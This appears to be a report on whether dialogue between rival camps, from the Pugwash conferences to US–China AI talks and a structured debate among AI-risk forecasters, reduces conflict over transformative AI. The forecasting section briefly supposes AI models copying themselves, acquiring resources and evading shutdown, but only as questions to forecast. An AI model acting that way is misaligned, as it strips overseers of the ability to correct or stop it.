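# International dialogue between rival camps as a way to reduce conflict over transformative AI

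## The disputes over transformative AI and the meetings meant to ease them

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Governments, companies and researchers disagree about how dangerous it would be, who should build it and who should control it. Diplomats, scientists and private funders have set up many meetings to ease these disputes, from closed talks between a few experts to United Nations assemblies of 193 states.

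The term "transformative AI" comes from philanthropy. Karnofsky used it in 2016 in *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence*, which explained the priorities of a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. He wanted a more inclusive term than "superintelligence" or "artificial general intelligence" (AGI, meaning AI that can stand in for human thinking on most or all tasks of economic or military importance). He roughly defined it as future AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compares four definitions, including his, and all four are somewhat ambiguous because nobody has spelled out which changes would count as comparable. This vagueness is partly useful for meetings, since people who disagree about whether machines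 will ever outthink humans can still discuss a technology with effects that large. But it also means that two delegations can sign the same statement while having different kinds of AI in mind.

### Divided researchers and rival states

Some researchers expect, or seriously fear, a catastrophe in which AI systems escape human control and kill or permanently disempower humanity. This view made headlines in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic, saying that neither it nor OpenAI, a previous employer, was "acting responsibly". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade above 10%. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen (2026) recounted both events and took the opposing view, saying he worries more about people using AI to oppress, hurt and kill other people. Among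 company heads, Anthropic's Dario Amodei warns that AI could wipe out humanity, while Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia calls this nonsense, according to Euronews' *Doomers vs boosters* (2026).

Other researchers expect gradual change that gives institutions time to adapt. The essay *AI as Normal Technology* defends this view, and the scenario *AI 2027* contradicts it. Still others work mainly on harms that people already suffer, such as biased decisions and disinformation. Their work is usually called "AI ethics", and work on catastrophic risks "AI safety". *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) sets out each side's main complaint. Ethics researchers object that talk of extinction draws money, talent and attention away from harms that fall on marginalised people now. Safety researchers and engineers reply that demands for "justice"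 or "inclusivity" are often too vague to build into a system.

Estimates of how many researchers hold each view depend heavily on the question asked. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers in the summer of 2024 and asked what one thing worried them most. Only 3% named existential risk, against 11% for malicious use and 9% for misinformation. Yet in a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median probability of 5%, and a mean of 16.2%, that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The two results are compatible, because a person can put a 5% chance on extinction and still worry more about fraud. Opinion has probably also moved since 2024. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the researchers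 in a survey favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems.

The safety and ethics camps have little to do with each other professionally. Roytburg and Miller mapped co-authorship across 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed inside one camp. Only 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the camps. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, used a language model to score 3,555 papers for how far each engaged with the other field. They classed 95.4% as disengaged, 59 papers as attempts at bridging and 32 as outright confrontation. A technical paper can leave out the other field simply because it has no bearing on the result, so disengagement is not always neglect. Even so, the two camps mostly neglect each other in print, and they confront each other there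 much less often than their public rows suggest.

The central dispute between states is over who will lead in AI, above all whether it will be the United States or China. US governments of both parties have used export controls and investment restrictions to keep advanced technology from strategic competitors. Experts at a January 2026 meeting, summarised by the Federation of American Scientists (2026), stressed that nobody can plan American AI strategy without considering China, but they cautioned against picturing a simple or symmetric "race". The two governments still have official contact, and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that in September 2026 they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and open a channel for AI-related incidents.

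The two divisions also overlap, and analysts in China and the United States evidently recognise the same quarrel. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (2026), from a centre at Fudan University in China, described an "increasingly polarized global debate" between people who insist on rapid advance and people who regard AI as an existential threat. It introduced a paper of the same title from RAND, an American research organisation, in which Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) tried to turn that debate towards concrete plans.

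### Beliefs, hostility and interests

Polarisation means two camps moving apart in their beliefs, becoming more hostile to each other, or both. People often use the word for clashes of interest as well. The distinction matters because a meeting can do a lot to change what people believe and how they regard each other, but much less to change what they want.

Some of the disputes are over beliefs about AI. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters, one seeing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. Many of the experts were unfamiliar with specific concepts from safety research. Someone who rejects a risk without having heard the argument for it might reconsider after talking with a person who knows the argument well, or might find a flaw in it and persuade the other person. The gap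 may also be narrower than it looks, as 78% of the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

Rival camps can remain hostile even when their beliefs are not far apart. Arguments between the ethics and safety communities sometimes end in personal and very public confrontations, according to *Measuring the Machine* (2026). Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh write that some critics attribute malign intent to the founders of AI safety, while some safety researchers dismiss ethics scholars as "AI capability deniers". It is hard to maintain such caricatures when talking in person with someone who does not fit them.

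Two sides with opposed interests can agree on the facts and still be in conflict, because they want different outcomes. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) modelled two countries that have the same information and the same view of the risks of a rushed AGI project. Each still has reason to rush when the advantage of being first outweighs those risks, even where both would do better by slowing down together. Talking more about the dangers would not help, since neither country is mistaken. They would need a deal that changes what each gains from rushing.

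Real disputes mix all of this. Amodei and Huang disagree about the facts, but both also run companies whose future depends on how governments treat AI. An outsider cannot easily tell how much they would still disagree if neither had a commercial stake.

### Who meets, and under what rules

Diplomats sort meetings by who takes part. Track 1 talks are official talks between governments. Track 2 talks involve only non-officials, typically academics, retired officers and former diplomats. Track 1.5 talks mix officials, often attending in a private capacity, with outside experts. In DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*, Jack Shanahan, a retired US general who takes part in unofficial talks with China on military AI, says the purpose of the talks is candid discussion between countries that might not manage it officially.

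In practice, the line between Track 1.5 and Track 2 is blurred. Founders Pledge, a charity that funds such dialogues, describes in *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy* an unspoken understanding that participants on both sides will brief their governments afterwards. Chinese participants attend only with official permission. The charity sees these ties to government as an advantage and recommends against funding any dialogue that has no route to policymakers.

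Multi-stakeholder dialogue includes companies, researchers or civil society groups alongside governments, which widens the range of views. But Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn of a common failure in shared venues, where the camps sit on parallel panels, each states its priorities, and nobody has to answer a hard question. The event then looks united even though the camps still disagree.

Many closed meetings run under the Chatham House Rule, named after the London institute where it originated. Participants may repeat what was said, but they may not reveal who said it, the speaker's affiliation or who else was present. This lets an official float an idea that the ministry has not approved. Where the Rule seems too weak, organisers may go "off the record", but the meaning of that label varies. Wilton Park, a British conference venue that asks participants to speak in a personal capacity, uses it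 for a protocol that forbids quoting or identifying a speaker without express permission, which is quite close to the Rule. Confidentiality also makes the results of a meeting harder to judge, because outsiders may never learn which delegate conceded a point.

### How talk could reduce conflict

Dialogue could reduce conflict in five ways: correcting false beliefs about the other side, making shared fears publicly known, building personal trust, creating a common body of evidence, and preparing proposals that governments can later adopt.

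One argument for dialogue is that rivals without contact can act on false beliefs about each other. After the United States renounced biological weapons under President Nixon and signed the treaty banning them, Soviet decision-makers apparently suspected a ploy. Ken Alibek, a defector from the Soviet programme Biopreparat, later wrote that its leaders took continuing defensive research at Fort Detrick as a sign of secret offensive work. The Soviet Union went on to run the largest biological weapons programme in history. Founders Pledge suggests that exchanges between experts might have averted this. Similar mistakes are easy to make about AI, because satellites cannot photograph a software capability and the same research can serve safety or advantage. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) cites former US officials who argue that talks serve US interests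 by giving Washington insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. But a delegation may also learn that its rival really is hostile, or come home with disinformation.

Two governments may also both fear an uncontrolled AI system and still hurry to develop AI, because each thinks the other is unafraid. Abraham and colleagues argue that incentives will favour acceleration until countries build coordination on "common knowledge" of the risks, a term from game theory for something that each side knows, knows the other knows, and so on. A public statement signed by both sides can create this common knowledge, which private briefings cannot easily do. Founders Pledge adds that a joint statement may counter the suspicion that one side is manipulating the other into slowing down. But a statement is easy to make, and scientists who sign one do not control their governments.

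Organisers mention personal trust more than any other benefit, but there is little evidence that it affects states. Psychologists have studied for 70 years whether contact between groups reduces prejudice. A 2006 meta-analysis that Founders Pledge cites found an average correlation of −0.215 between contact and prejudice, which corresponds to less than 5% of the variation in prejudice. The charity does not base its case on this research. Prejudice may not be what divides two states, and making a delegate friendlier does not by itself change the attitude of their ministry. More modestly, trust helps participants decide how much weight to give to what the other side says. Organisers report that Chinese participants often read prepared statements in the formal sessions and speak more candidly over dinner or drinks, so much of the value may come from the informal hours.

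Rival camps can build a common body of evidence about the technology rather than about each other. Sometimes this starts with defining terms. Shanahan recalled American and Chinese experts "talking past each other" about lethal autonomous weapons until both sides put their definitions in print. On a larger scale, organisers can ask many experts the same questions in several rounds. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used this method to have 272 experts rate 24 risks. The experts gave five of them a more than 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes by 2030, even if society took pragmatic precautions. Catastrophe was defined by thresholds such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The five risks were dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power. Because the list isn't limited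 to either camp's worries, it is harder to maintain that one set must crowd out the other.

Finally, outsiders can do work that diplomats lack the time or technical knowledge to do. Founders Pledge calls this a "diplomatic subsidy". Experts draft definitions, testing standards or even treaty language, and officials use whatever they find helpful. Officials can also float a "trial balloon" at an unofficial meeting by having a participant raise an idea to see whether the other side finds it acceptable. If it doesn't, no government is embarrassed. Unofficial groups can keep working on a proposal after a new president takes office. The danger is that the experts who happen to attend gain influence over those who don't.

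### Judging what a meeting achieved

Organisers tend to describe success with phrases such as "common ground" or "building trust", which could describe almost any polite meeting. This report applies a stricter scale of five outcomes to seven cases: the Pugwash conferences of the Cold War, structured debates between rival AI researchers, joint statements by Chinese and Western scientists, the AI summits, the unofficial and the official US–China talks, and the United Nations Global Dialogue.

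| Outcome | Meaning | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the other side | Participants can state the other side's position in terms it accepts | A summary or set of definitions that both sides approve |
| Change of belief | Participants revise their own view on a disputed question | Answers to the same question before and after |
| Joint text | Both sides put their names to one document | The text and its signatories |
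| Commitment by a named party | A particular government, company or group promises a specific action or restraint | A promise clear enough that others could notice a breach |
| Changed conduct | A party acts differently from how it would otherwise have acted | Altered programmes, spending, rules or deployments |

Changed conduct matters most for reducing conflict and is the hardest to demonstrate. The outcomes don't have to occur in order. Rivals can sign a joint text even if nobody has changed their mind, and a government can quietly change its policy without any agreement.

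Even when good things follow a meeting, the meeting may not have caused them. Parties that are willing to cooperate are more likely to meet, and also more likely to reach an agreement whether or not they meet. A simple comparison between rivals who talk and rivals who do not will therefore overstate the benefits of talking. For this reason, Founders Pledge gives little weight to a study of conflict mediation by Tobias Böhmelt, which it cites as weak evidence. The study found that official mediation backed by unofficial talks was about 1.2 times as effective as official mediation alone.

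Selection affects individuals as well. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a public Harvard University event on existential risk from AI gave a median estimate of around 50% for the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment before anyone had spoken. The comparable median among AI researchers in 2023 was 5%. Differences in wording and date explain part of the gap, but people who attend such an event are plainly not a cross-section of the field, and what changes their minds may not persuade people who didn't attend.

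Participants' testimony has its own bias. One member of the unofficial US–China group told DefenseScoop that without Track 2 dialogues, AI would probably not have been on the list of results from the November 2023 summit between Presidents Biden and Xi. That may be right, but the speaker was anonymous and had spent years on those dialogues, and both governments had plenty of other reasons to discuss AI by then.

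It is easier to credit a dialogue with an effect when a particular message can be traced from the meeting to a decision. In 2020 parts of the Chinese military apparently believed that the United States was about to attack in the South China Sea. A former US policymaker told Founders Pledge that Chinese officials signalled this fear through unofficial and semi-official dialogues, that it reached the leadership of the Defense Department, and that American commanders then phoned their counterparts to say no attack was coming. Few claims for the value of dialogue are this specific about who told whom, but the account of how the warning travelled comes from a single unnamed official.

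## Scientists across the Cold War divide: the Pugwash conferences

Starting in 1957, the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs brought together scientists from the United States, the Soviet Union and other countries to discuss nuclear weapons in private. In 1995 the conferences shared the Nobel Peace Prize with the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who had done most to organise them. They are the usual example of successful unofficial diplomacy, although historians still disagree about whether they changed either superpower's actions.

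### From a manifesto to a fishing village

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific showered a Japanese fishing boat with radioactive dust. The whole crew became ill, and one died. As alarm about the new bomb grew, the philosopher Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein drew up a manifesto, which Russell read out in London on 9 July 1955. Its eleven signatories, nine of them Nobel laureates, asked governments to settle their disputes peacefully and scientists to "assemble in conference". Only one signatory, the Polish physicist Leopold Infeld, came from the Eastern bloc.

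Russell and his colleagues first planned to meet in India, but the Suez crisis prevented this. Money was hard to find. Two businessmen, Aristotle Onassis and Cyrus Eaton, offered to pay, and each wanted to choose the location, as Karnofsky (2019) recounts in *History of Philanthropy Literature Review*. The scientists accepted Eaton's offer, so they met in July 1957 in his birthplace, the Nova Scotia fishing village of Pugwash. Twenty-two scientists attended, including four from the Soviet Union.

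Eaton had no say over the programme, but American anticommunists used his friendship with the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev and his acceptance of the Lenin Peace Prize in 1960 to attack the conferences. That autumn three leading American participants announced in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that he could no longer fund any event and could attend only as a guest, as Sachse describes in *Patronage Impossible*. Without Eaton's money, the American group was short of funds. It estimated that it needed $50,000 for 1963 (around $410,000 in 2019 money), but in most years it had about half that until the Ford Foundation began to help in the mid-1960s.

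### Who came, and how they talked

A small Continuing Committee, which included Russell, Rotblat and the Soviet physicist Dmitri Skobeltsyn, decided whom to invite. It relied heavily on personal recommendations, and an invitation one year did not guarantee another. The founders wanted access to governments rather than a mass following. *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* (Kraft and Sachse, 2020) calls the organisation "avowedly elitist". By 1967 about 430 scientists had attended at least once.

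Conferences usually lasted three to five days. Delegates circulated papers beforehand and argued over them in plenary sessions and, from 1961, in working groups. The committee imposed the Chatham House Rule, set aside small rooms for impromptu meetings and arranged plenty of picnics, concerts and cocktail parties. Leo Szilard, a physicist who had worked on the atomic bomb, attended the first conference. In his account, *Leo Szilard: The First Pugwash*, he singled out the informal discussions, in which a man could answer with just a frown or a smile.

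The founders claimed that scientists share a common language and can set aside national loyalties while they talk. In practice, delegates postured along bloc lines throughout, especially during crises. Kraft and Sachse regard the claim as a useful myth because it gave people from hostile countries a reason to come and keep coming back.

The Soviet, Czechoslovak and Chinese governments chose delegates they considered politically reliable, and briefed and debriefed them. This seriously limited free discussion, but it also meant that what an American said over dinner had a good chance of reaching Moscow. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista, whose *Unarmed Forces* (1999) is the standard work on the subject, calls this the "paradox of state strength". In a centralised state few outsiders can reach the leadership, but those who do may have considerable influence. American scientists could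 criticise their government freely, but had to compete with everyone else who wanted its attention.

Some Western participants were insiders too. In *Article Review Forum No. 852* (Evangelista, Clavarino et al., 2019), which discusses newer research on Pugwash, the historian John Krige points to Jerome Wiesner, who became President Kennedy's science adviser. Krige writes that nobody needed to groom Wiesner because he could be relied on to present the views then under discussion in Washington. From about 1960, Western governments deliberately sent such people, including Henry Kissinger. By then Pugwash was in effect a Track 1.5 forum, though everyone still attended as an individual.

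### Detecting underground tests

Governments could detect nuclear explosions in the atmosphere from far away. Small underground explosions were harder to detect because their tremors look much like those of earthquakes. The United States therefore wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. The Soviet government considered such visits a pretext for spying.

Official experts from both blocs met in Geneva in 1958 and agreed on a report on how to police a test ban, and the nuclear powers stopped testing later that year. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) describes how doubts about verification and domestic pressure to resume testing hampered the negotiations. The moratorium held for nearly three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, despite four years of friendly contact between scientists through Pugwash. A Pugwash conference met in Vermont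 that month, and Rotblat recalled that the news "cast a deep shadow over the gathering".

At the tenth conference, in London in September 1962, a few American and Soviet participants proposed a way to manage with fewer inspections. Each country would accept sealed, automatic seismic stations on its territory, soon called "black boxes", which would record tremors from much closer and show signs of any tampering. With fewer tremors left unexplained, foreign inspectors would need to make fewer visits.

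That December, the Soviet government took up the idea, and Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy offering three of these stations and two or three inspections a year. The proposal can be traced from a meeting of scientists to a letter between heads of government within about three months, which is rare in unofficial diplomacy.

Then the negotiations stalled. The Americans wanted eight to ten inspections a year and later came down to seven. Khrushchev believed that the American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had already indicated two to four would be enough, but Kennedy replied that Dean had not said this. The black boxes had narrowed the technical problem, but the two governments still disagreed about how many foreign inspections to allow on Soviet territory.

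Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States broke the deadlock by leaving underground tests out of the treaty. They initialled the Partial Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 25 July 1963 and signed it eleven days later. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Jacobson and Stein (1966), in *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*, describe it as the first major formal arms control agreement between the two sides. The West had already proposed a draft of this limited ban on 27 August 1962, before the London conference met. The final treaty had no need for black boxes and did not include them.

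British Pugwash's *Pugwash history* says that the conferences "contributed to the elaboration" of the treaty, and Karnofsky notes that people closely involved in the negotiations credited them too. The conferences may well have helped keep both governments interested in a ban, but there were other strong reasons to sign one in 1963. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened Kennedy and Khrushchev the previous October. Krige points out that even the State Department's short history links the treaty's origins to public concern about fallout. Norman Cousins, an American magazine editor, was also carrying messages between the two leaders during the same months, so Pugwash was not the only unofficial channel.

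### The argument against missile defences

The second episode concerned anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), which both superpowers were developing in the early 1960s to shoot down incoming nuclear missiles. Some American scientists had come to think these defences would make both countries less safe, for two reasons.

One was the arms race. Suppose a country wants 200 of its warheads to get through, and its rival builds a shield that stops half of all incoming warheads. The country can respond by deploying 400. Since extra warheads were cheaper than extra defences, a shield would probably lead both sides to build more warheads.

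The other was that shields could make a crisis more dangerous. A shield that could not stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles the other side had left after a surprise strike. If both sides had shields, whoever struck first would have an advantage, and each would have reason to fear that the other was about to strike.

This argument was not at all obvious in Moscow. Soviet strategists still planned to strike first if an American attack looked imminent, and defending one's own cities sounds harmless. The Americans made their case at a Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, in January 1964. Mikhail Millionshchikov, who led the Soviet delegation, was deeply sceptical. By the end of the year, after several smaller meetings with American scientists, he was noticeably more sympathetic, according to two Americans who had met him before and afterwards.

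Evangelista's evidence suggests that these extra meetings mattered a great deal, because the large annual conference left too little time to persuade anyone. Many took place in the Soviet-American Disarmament Study Group, a bilateral offshoot of Pugwash. Individuals also travelled. Jeremy Stone, who later ran the Federation of American Scientists, went to Moscow five times in the late 1960s to argue for an ABM treaty, according to Physics Today's *Gorbachev's unofficial arms control advisers*.

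The Soviet leadership took longer to persuade. In June 1967 President Johnson and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, put the argument to Premier Alexei Kosygin at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, and Kosygin rejected it. At a conference the same year, a leading Soviet scientist spoke in favour of limits and a Soviet military official spoke against them. Their open disagreement caught the attention of Soviet political leaders. Soviet officials then attended a meeting of the study group in December.

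Official arms talks began in 1969, and in May 1972 the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. It allowed each country two defended sites, one around its capital and one around a missile field. In 1974 they reduced the limit to one site each. By that time Soviet negotiators were using the strategic argument themselves.

The evidence is weakest for the link between the Soviet scientists and the Soviet leaders. Millionshchikov and his colleagues had personal and institutional access to the leaders, but hardly any record survives of what they told them. Soviet leaders could also have learned the argument from American officials, as Kosygin did at Glassboro, or repeated it only because the Americans wanted to hear it.

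### How much credit the scientists deserve

Adler (1992), in *The Emergence of Cooperation*, offers a general explanation of why scientists might matter in such cases. Nobody had ever fought a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons, so leaders could not learn from experience. They depended on theories and models from a fairly small American "epistemic community", a network of recognised experts with shared ideas about cause and effect. Many of its members knew one another from an arms control seminar that Harvard and MIT ran around 1960. Some then joined the government, while others carried the ideas to Soviet colleagues. Adler describes Pugwash as a "switchboard" for making and maintaining these connections. On this account, the conferences spread the case against missile defences but did not produce it.

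To check the Soviet side, Evangelista gained access after the Cold War to the Moscow archives of the Academy of Sciences, the Communist Party's Central Committee and the Foreign Ministry. In *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War* (2023) he presents one of his main finds, a report that Millionshchikov wrote in September 1972. In it, Millionshchikov credited Pugwash proposals with contributing to six agreements, among them the test ban, the ABM Treaty and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. But as Evangelista notes elsewhere, Millionshchikov was trying to justify continued government support, so he had reason to overstate Pugwash's influence. According to interview notes published by Russian Peace and Democracy as *Matthew Evangelista, 1994*, the Soviet archives held less than one might have hoped.

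Sceptics can explain both treaties without crediting the scientists. By the early 1970s the two arsenals were roughly equal, the arms race was a heavy burden on the Soviet economy, and General Secretary Leonid Brezhnev wanted an agreement with Washington. Soviet engineers had also run into serious trouble with their own missile defences, and if Soviet leaders had concluded that the technology didn't work, they gave up very little by limiting it. On the American side, *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that the Nixon administration pursued disarmament, stability and advantage over the Soviet Union at the same time in the ABM negotiations. Those aims would have given it reason to want a treaty without Pugwash.

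Another problem is that Rotblat himself wrote many of the early accounts of Pugwash. Historians have few records to check because participants preferred to handle sensitive business in person or by telephone, which protected them at the time. Kraft and Sachse suggest treating the longevity of Pugwash as a sign of its usefulness. That seems too generous, since a government may keep sending delegates because it values the propaganda or the intelligence.

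Some governments used the meetings for their own ends. Chinese scientists attended until China tested its first bomb in 1964, and the historian Gordon Barrett argues that their participation was partly meant to obscure the country's nuclear ambitions. Krige thinks this is unfair, because the other delegations had national strategies too, and several came from countries that already had the bomb.

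The argument from state interests is strong for the test ban but weaker for the ABM Treaty. Whether the scientists were decisive in the ABM Treaty depends on how much hope Soviet leaders still had for missile defence around 1970. If they had given up on it, they would probably have signed anyway. If some of them still believed in it, as Evangelista thinks, they needed a reason to give up a weapon that might work, and the scientists had provided one. The evidence does not settle this, but it does show that Soviet scientists changed their minds and that their new view was available in Moscow when the leadership was looking for an agreement.

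### What the treaties left undone

The Partial Test Ban Treaty reduced fallout far more than it slowed the arms race. The three signatories moved their tests underground, and most of the nuclear tests in history took place after 1963. France and China refused to sign and tested in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980. Negotiators did not complete a treaty banning all tests until 1996.

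The ABM Treaty restricted defences against ballistic missiles but not the missiles themselves. An interim agreement signed on the same day froze the number of missile launchers without limiting how many warheads each missile could carry, and the Soviet stockpile kept growing quickly. The United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002.

By the 1960s the American and Soviet delegates took nuclear deterrence as their starting point. Several Japanese members objected, seeing this as close to a betrayal of the Russell–Einstein Manifesto, which had called for an end to the arms race. The superpower delegates found common ground partly by setting aside the question that mattered most to their Japanese colleagues.

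On the five outcomes, the two episodes score differently.

| Outcome | Underground tests, 1962–63 | Missile defences, 1964–72 |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the other side | Good: the black boxes addressed both American fears of cheating and Soviet fears of spying | Good: Soviet scientists learned to state the American argument |
| Change of belief | Little evidence | Strong evidence for Millionshchikov, and likely for others |
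| Joint text | Yes, the black-box proposal | Only the treaty itself, which governments wrote |
| Commitment by a named party | Khrushchev's offer of three stations, which lapsed | Treaty limits on both superpowers, with the scientists' share disputed |
| Changed conduct | Three powers stopped testing above ground, mostly for other reasons | Both limited their defences, perhaps partly because of the scientists |

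### What carries over to AI

Adler's explanation applies best to AI. Nobody has experience of transformative AI, so political leaders must again rely on theories and models that they need specialists to explain. A Chinese or American official has reason to discount a warning from the rival government, but may listen to a respected scientist at home who has tested the argument in debate with foreign colleagues. The practical lessons also apply, namely to meet repeatedly in small groups, to be discreet, and to choose participants whom their own governments trust. Organisers of the recent dialogues between Chinese and Western AI scientists have adopted much of this format.

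Contact itself is less valuable now than when Pugwash began, because Soviet and American scientists then had almost no other chance to discuss security together. Evangelista observes that relations between Chinese and American societies are much more extensive, so meetings between arms control scientists are no longer so "special". He also leaves open whether Chinese scientists have the kind of access to their leaders that Soviet academicians had, and whether China's leaders would overrule their security establishment on a scientist's advice.

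An agreement on AI would also involve different parties. In 1963 a few governments ran every nuclear weapons programme, and the test ban treaty signed in Moscow bound most of those who could test a bomb. Private companies build most advanced AI, and they have investors, customers and competitors. Even if two heads of government agreed, each would then have to restrain companies at home, including some that their government regards as national assets.

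Arms agreements were also easier to verify than an AI agreement would be. An atmospheric explosion spreads radioactive debris that other countries can collect, and missile defences needed enormous radars that satellites could photograph. Even so, negotiators could not agree on how to check for small underground tests and had to exempt them. A developer can copy software in minutes, or train a dangerous model in a data centre that looks the same from above as one serving ordinary customers. An AI agreement limited to what outsiders can easily observe might therefore leave out the most worrying activity, much as the 1963 treaty left out underground tests.

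Perhaps the most important difference is how much governments would have to give up. The Pugwash scientists were, at best, recommending a sacrifice that leaders were already half inclined to make, since test explosions had hardly any commercial value and both superpowers had reason to doubt that missile defences would ever work. AI scientists would have to recommend a much larger sacrifice, because advanced AI already earns money and does useful work, and each government can hope that a lead in it will bring lasting military and economic power.

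## Rival AI researchers in structured debate

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies prediction, had 22 people who disagreed about the danger of AI debate it for eight weeks, and recorded their estimates of the risk before and after. This measured directly whether the participants changed their minds, something historians of Pugwash have to infer about its delegates from letters and recollections. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024) reported in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that both sides could explain each other's arguments by the end but had hardly changed their estimates. *Risk Analysis* published a journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in 2025.

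The project was an adversarial collaboration, a joint study in which people who disagree settle on methods and tests in advance. The two sides usually run an experiment together. No experiment can test whether AI will destroy humanity by 2100, so the participants instead looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change a person's mind about the larger dispute.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned participants

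The sceptics had taken part in the institute's 2022 forecasting tournament, where they put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1%. Nine were "superforecasters", generalists with outstanding records in forecasting contests, and two were experts in a relevant field. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew AI well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that funded the project and is now called Coefficient Giving, recommended some of them.

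Every participant estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This was strictly defined as either human extinction or a period of at least a million years in which the world's population stays below one million or its economy stays below $1 trillion a year.

Participants argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. Moderators ran about 35 of the calls and stepped in when forum exchanges turned combative. The sceptics also read a series of essays on AI risk and questioned outside experts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

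Over the eight weeks, the sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. This slight convergence may owe little to the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six said they had done so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously. GPT-4 had come out only weeks before the project started. The project had no control group of similar people who followed the news without joining the debate, so nobody can say how much the debate contributed.

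### How the institute scored cruxes

The institute wanted cruxes that events would settle by 2030. Staff and participants came up with about 250 ideas. Staff turned 33 of them into precise questions, which participants answered in about ten minutes each. Staff also asked four questions that called for about an hour each. Participants estimated how likely each event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if the event happened. The researchers used these answers to work out each participant's estimate of the risk if the event did not happen.

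The first score, "value of information", measures how much a person can expect to learn from the answer. Let *r* be the person's present estimate of the risk and *c* the chance that the event happens. Let *r*₁ be the estimate the person would hold if it happened, and *r*₀ the estimate if it did not. Then:

value of information = *c* × D(*r*₁, *r*) + (1 − *c*) × D(*r*₀, *r*)

Here D(*a*, *b*) = *a* log(*a*/*b*) + (1 − *a*) log((1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*)), a standard measure of how far apart two probabilities are. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She sees a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will show it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. Her estimate would rise to 28% if that happened and fall to 15.7% if it did not. With logarithms to base 10, the question scores 0.0045, about 2% of the score for learning with certainty whether the catastrophe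 will happen. The concerned group's best questions had similar scores.

The second score, "value of discrimination", measures how much the answer should narrow the gap between two people. The researchers calculated it for all 121 pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. The best crux was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the most advanced models can plan their own replication, acquire resources and evade deactivation "in the wild". METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The pair with the median score were participants the researchers call Blake and Yael.

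| | Present estimate of risk | Chance of such a finding | Risk if METR finds these abilities | Risk if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake (sceptic) | 0.20% | 15% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael (concerned) | 22.9% | 31.5% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Gap between them | 22.7 points | | 30.3 points | 19.2 points |

Blake and Yael disagree about how likely the finding is, so the researchers took the geometric mean of their odds. Blake's odds are 15 to 85, or 0.176, and Yael's are 31.5 to 68.5, or 0.460. The square root of 0.176 × 0.460 is 0.285, which corresponds to a probability of 22.2%. The expected gap is 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points, one point less than before. Rosenberg and colleagues measured the gap with D instead of subtraction. On that scale, the crux removes 5.35% of the disagreement, which they translate into 1.2 points.

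This pair would move closer together only if METR did not find the abilities. If it did, Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all, widening the gap. By Yael's own odds, the expected gap does not shrink (0.315 × 30.3 + 0.685 × 19.2 = 22.7), because nobody can consistently expect future evidence to push their view in a particular direction. The gap narrows on average only because Blake considers the finding less likely than Yael does.

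Several common topics of public debate were useless as cruxes. The median person in each group would not have changed their estimate on learning that US economic growth had averaged 4% a year, or that the US government had made testing of AI systems compulsory. The sceptics' low estimates also limited how much any crux could matter, because someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently believe there is more than a 10% chance that they will later put it above 1%.

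### Why understanding did not bring agreement

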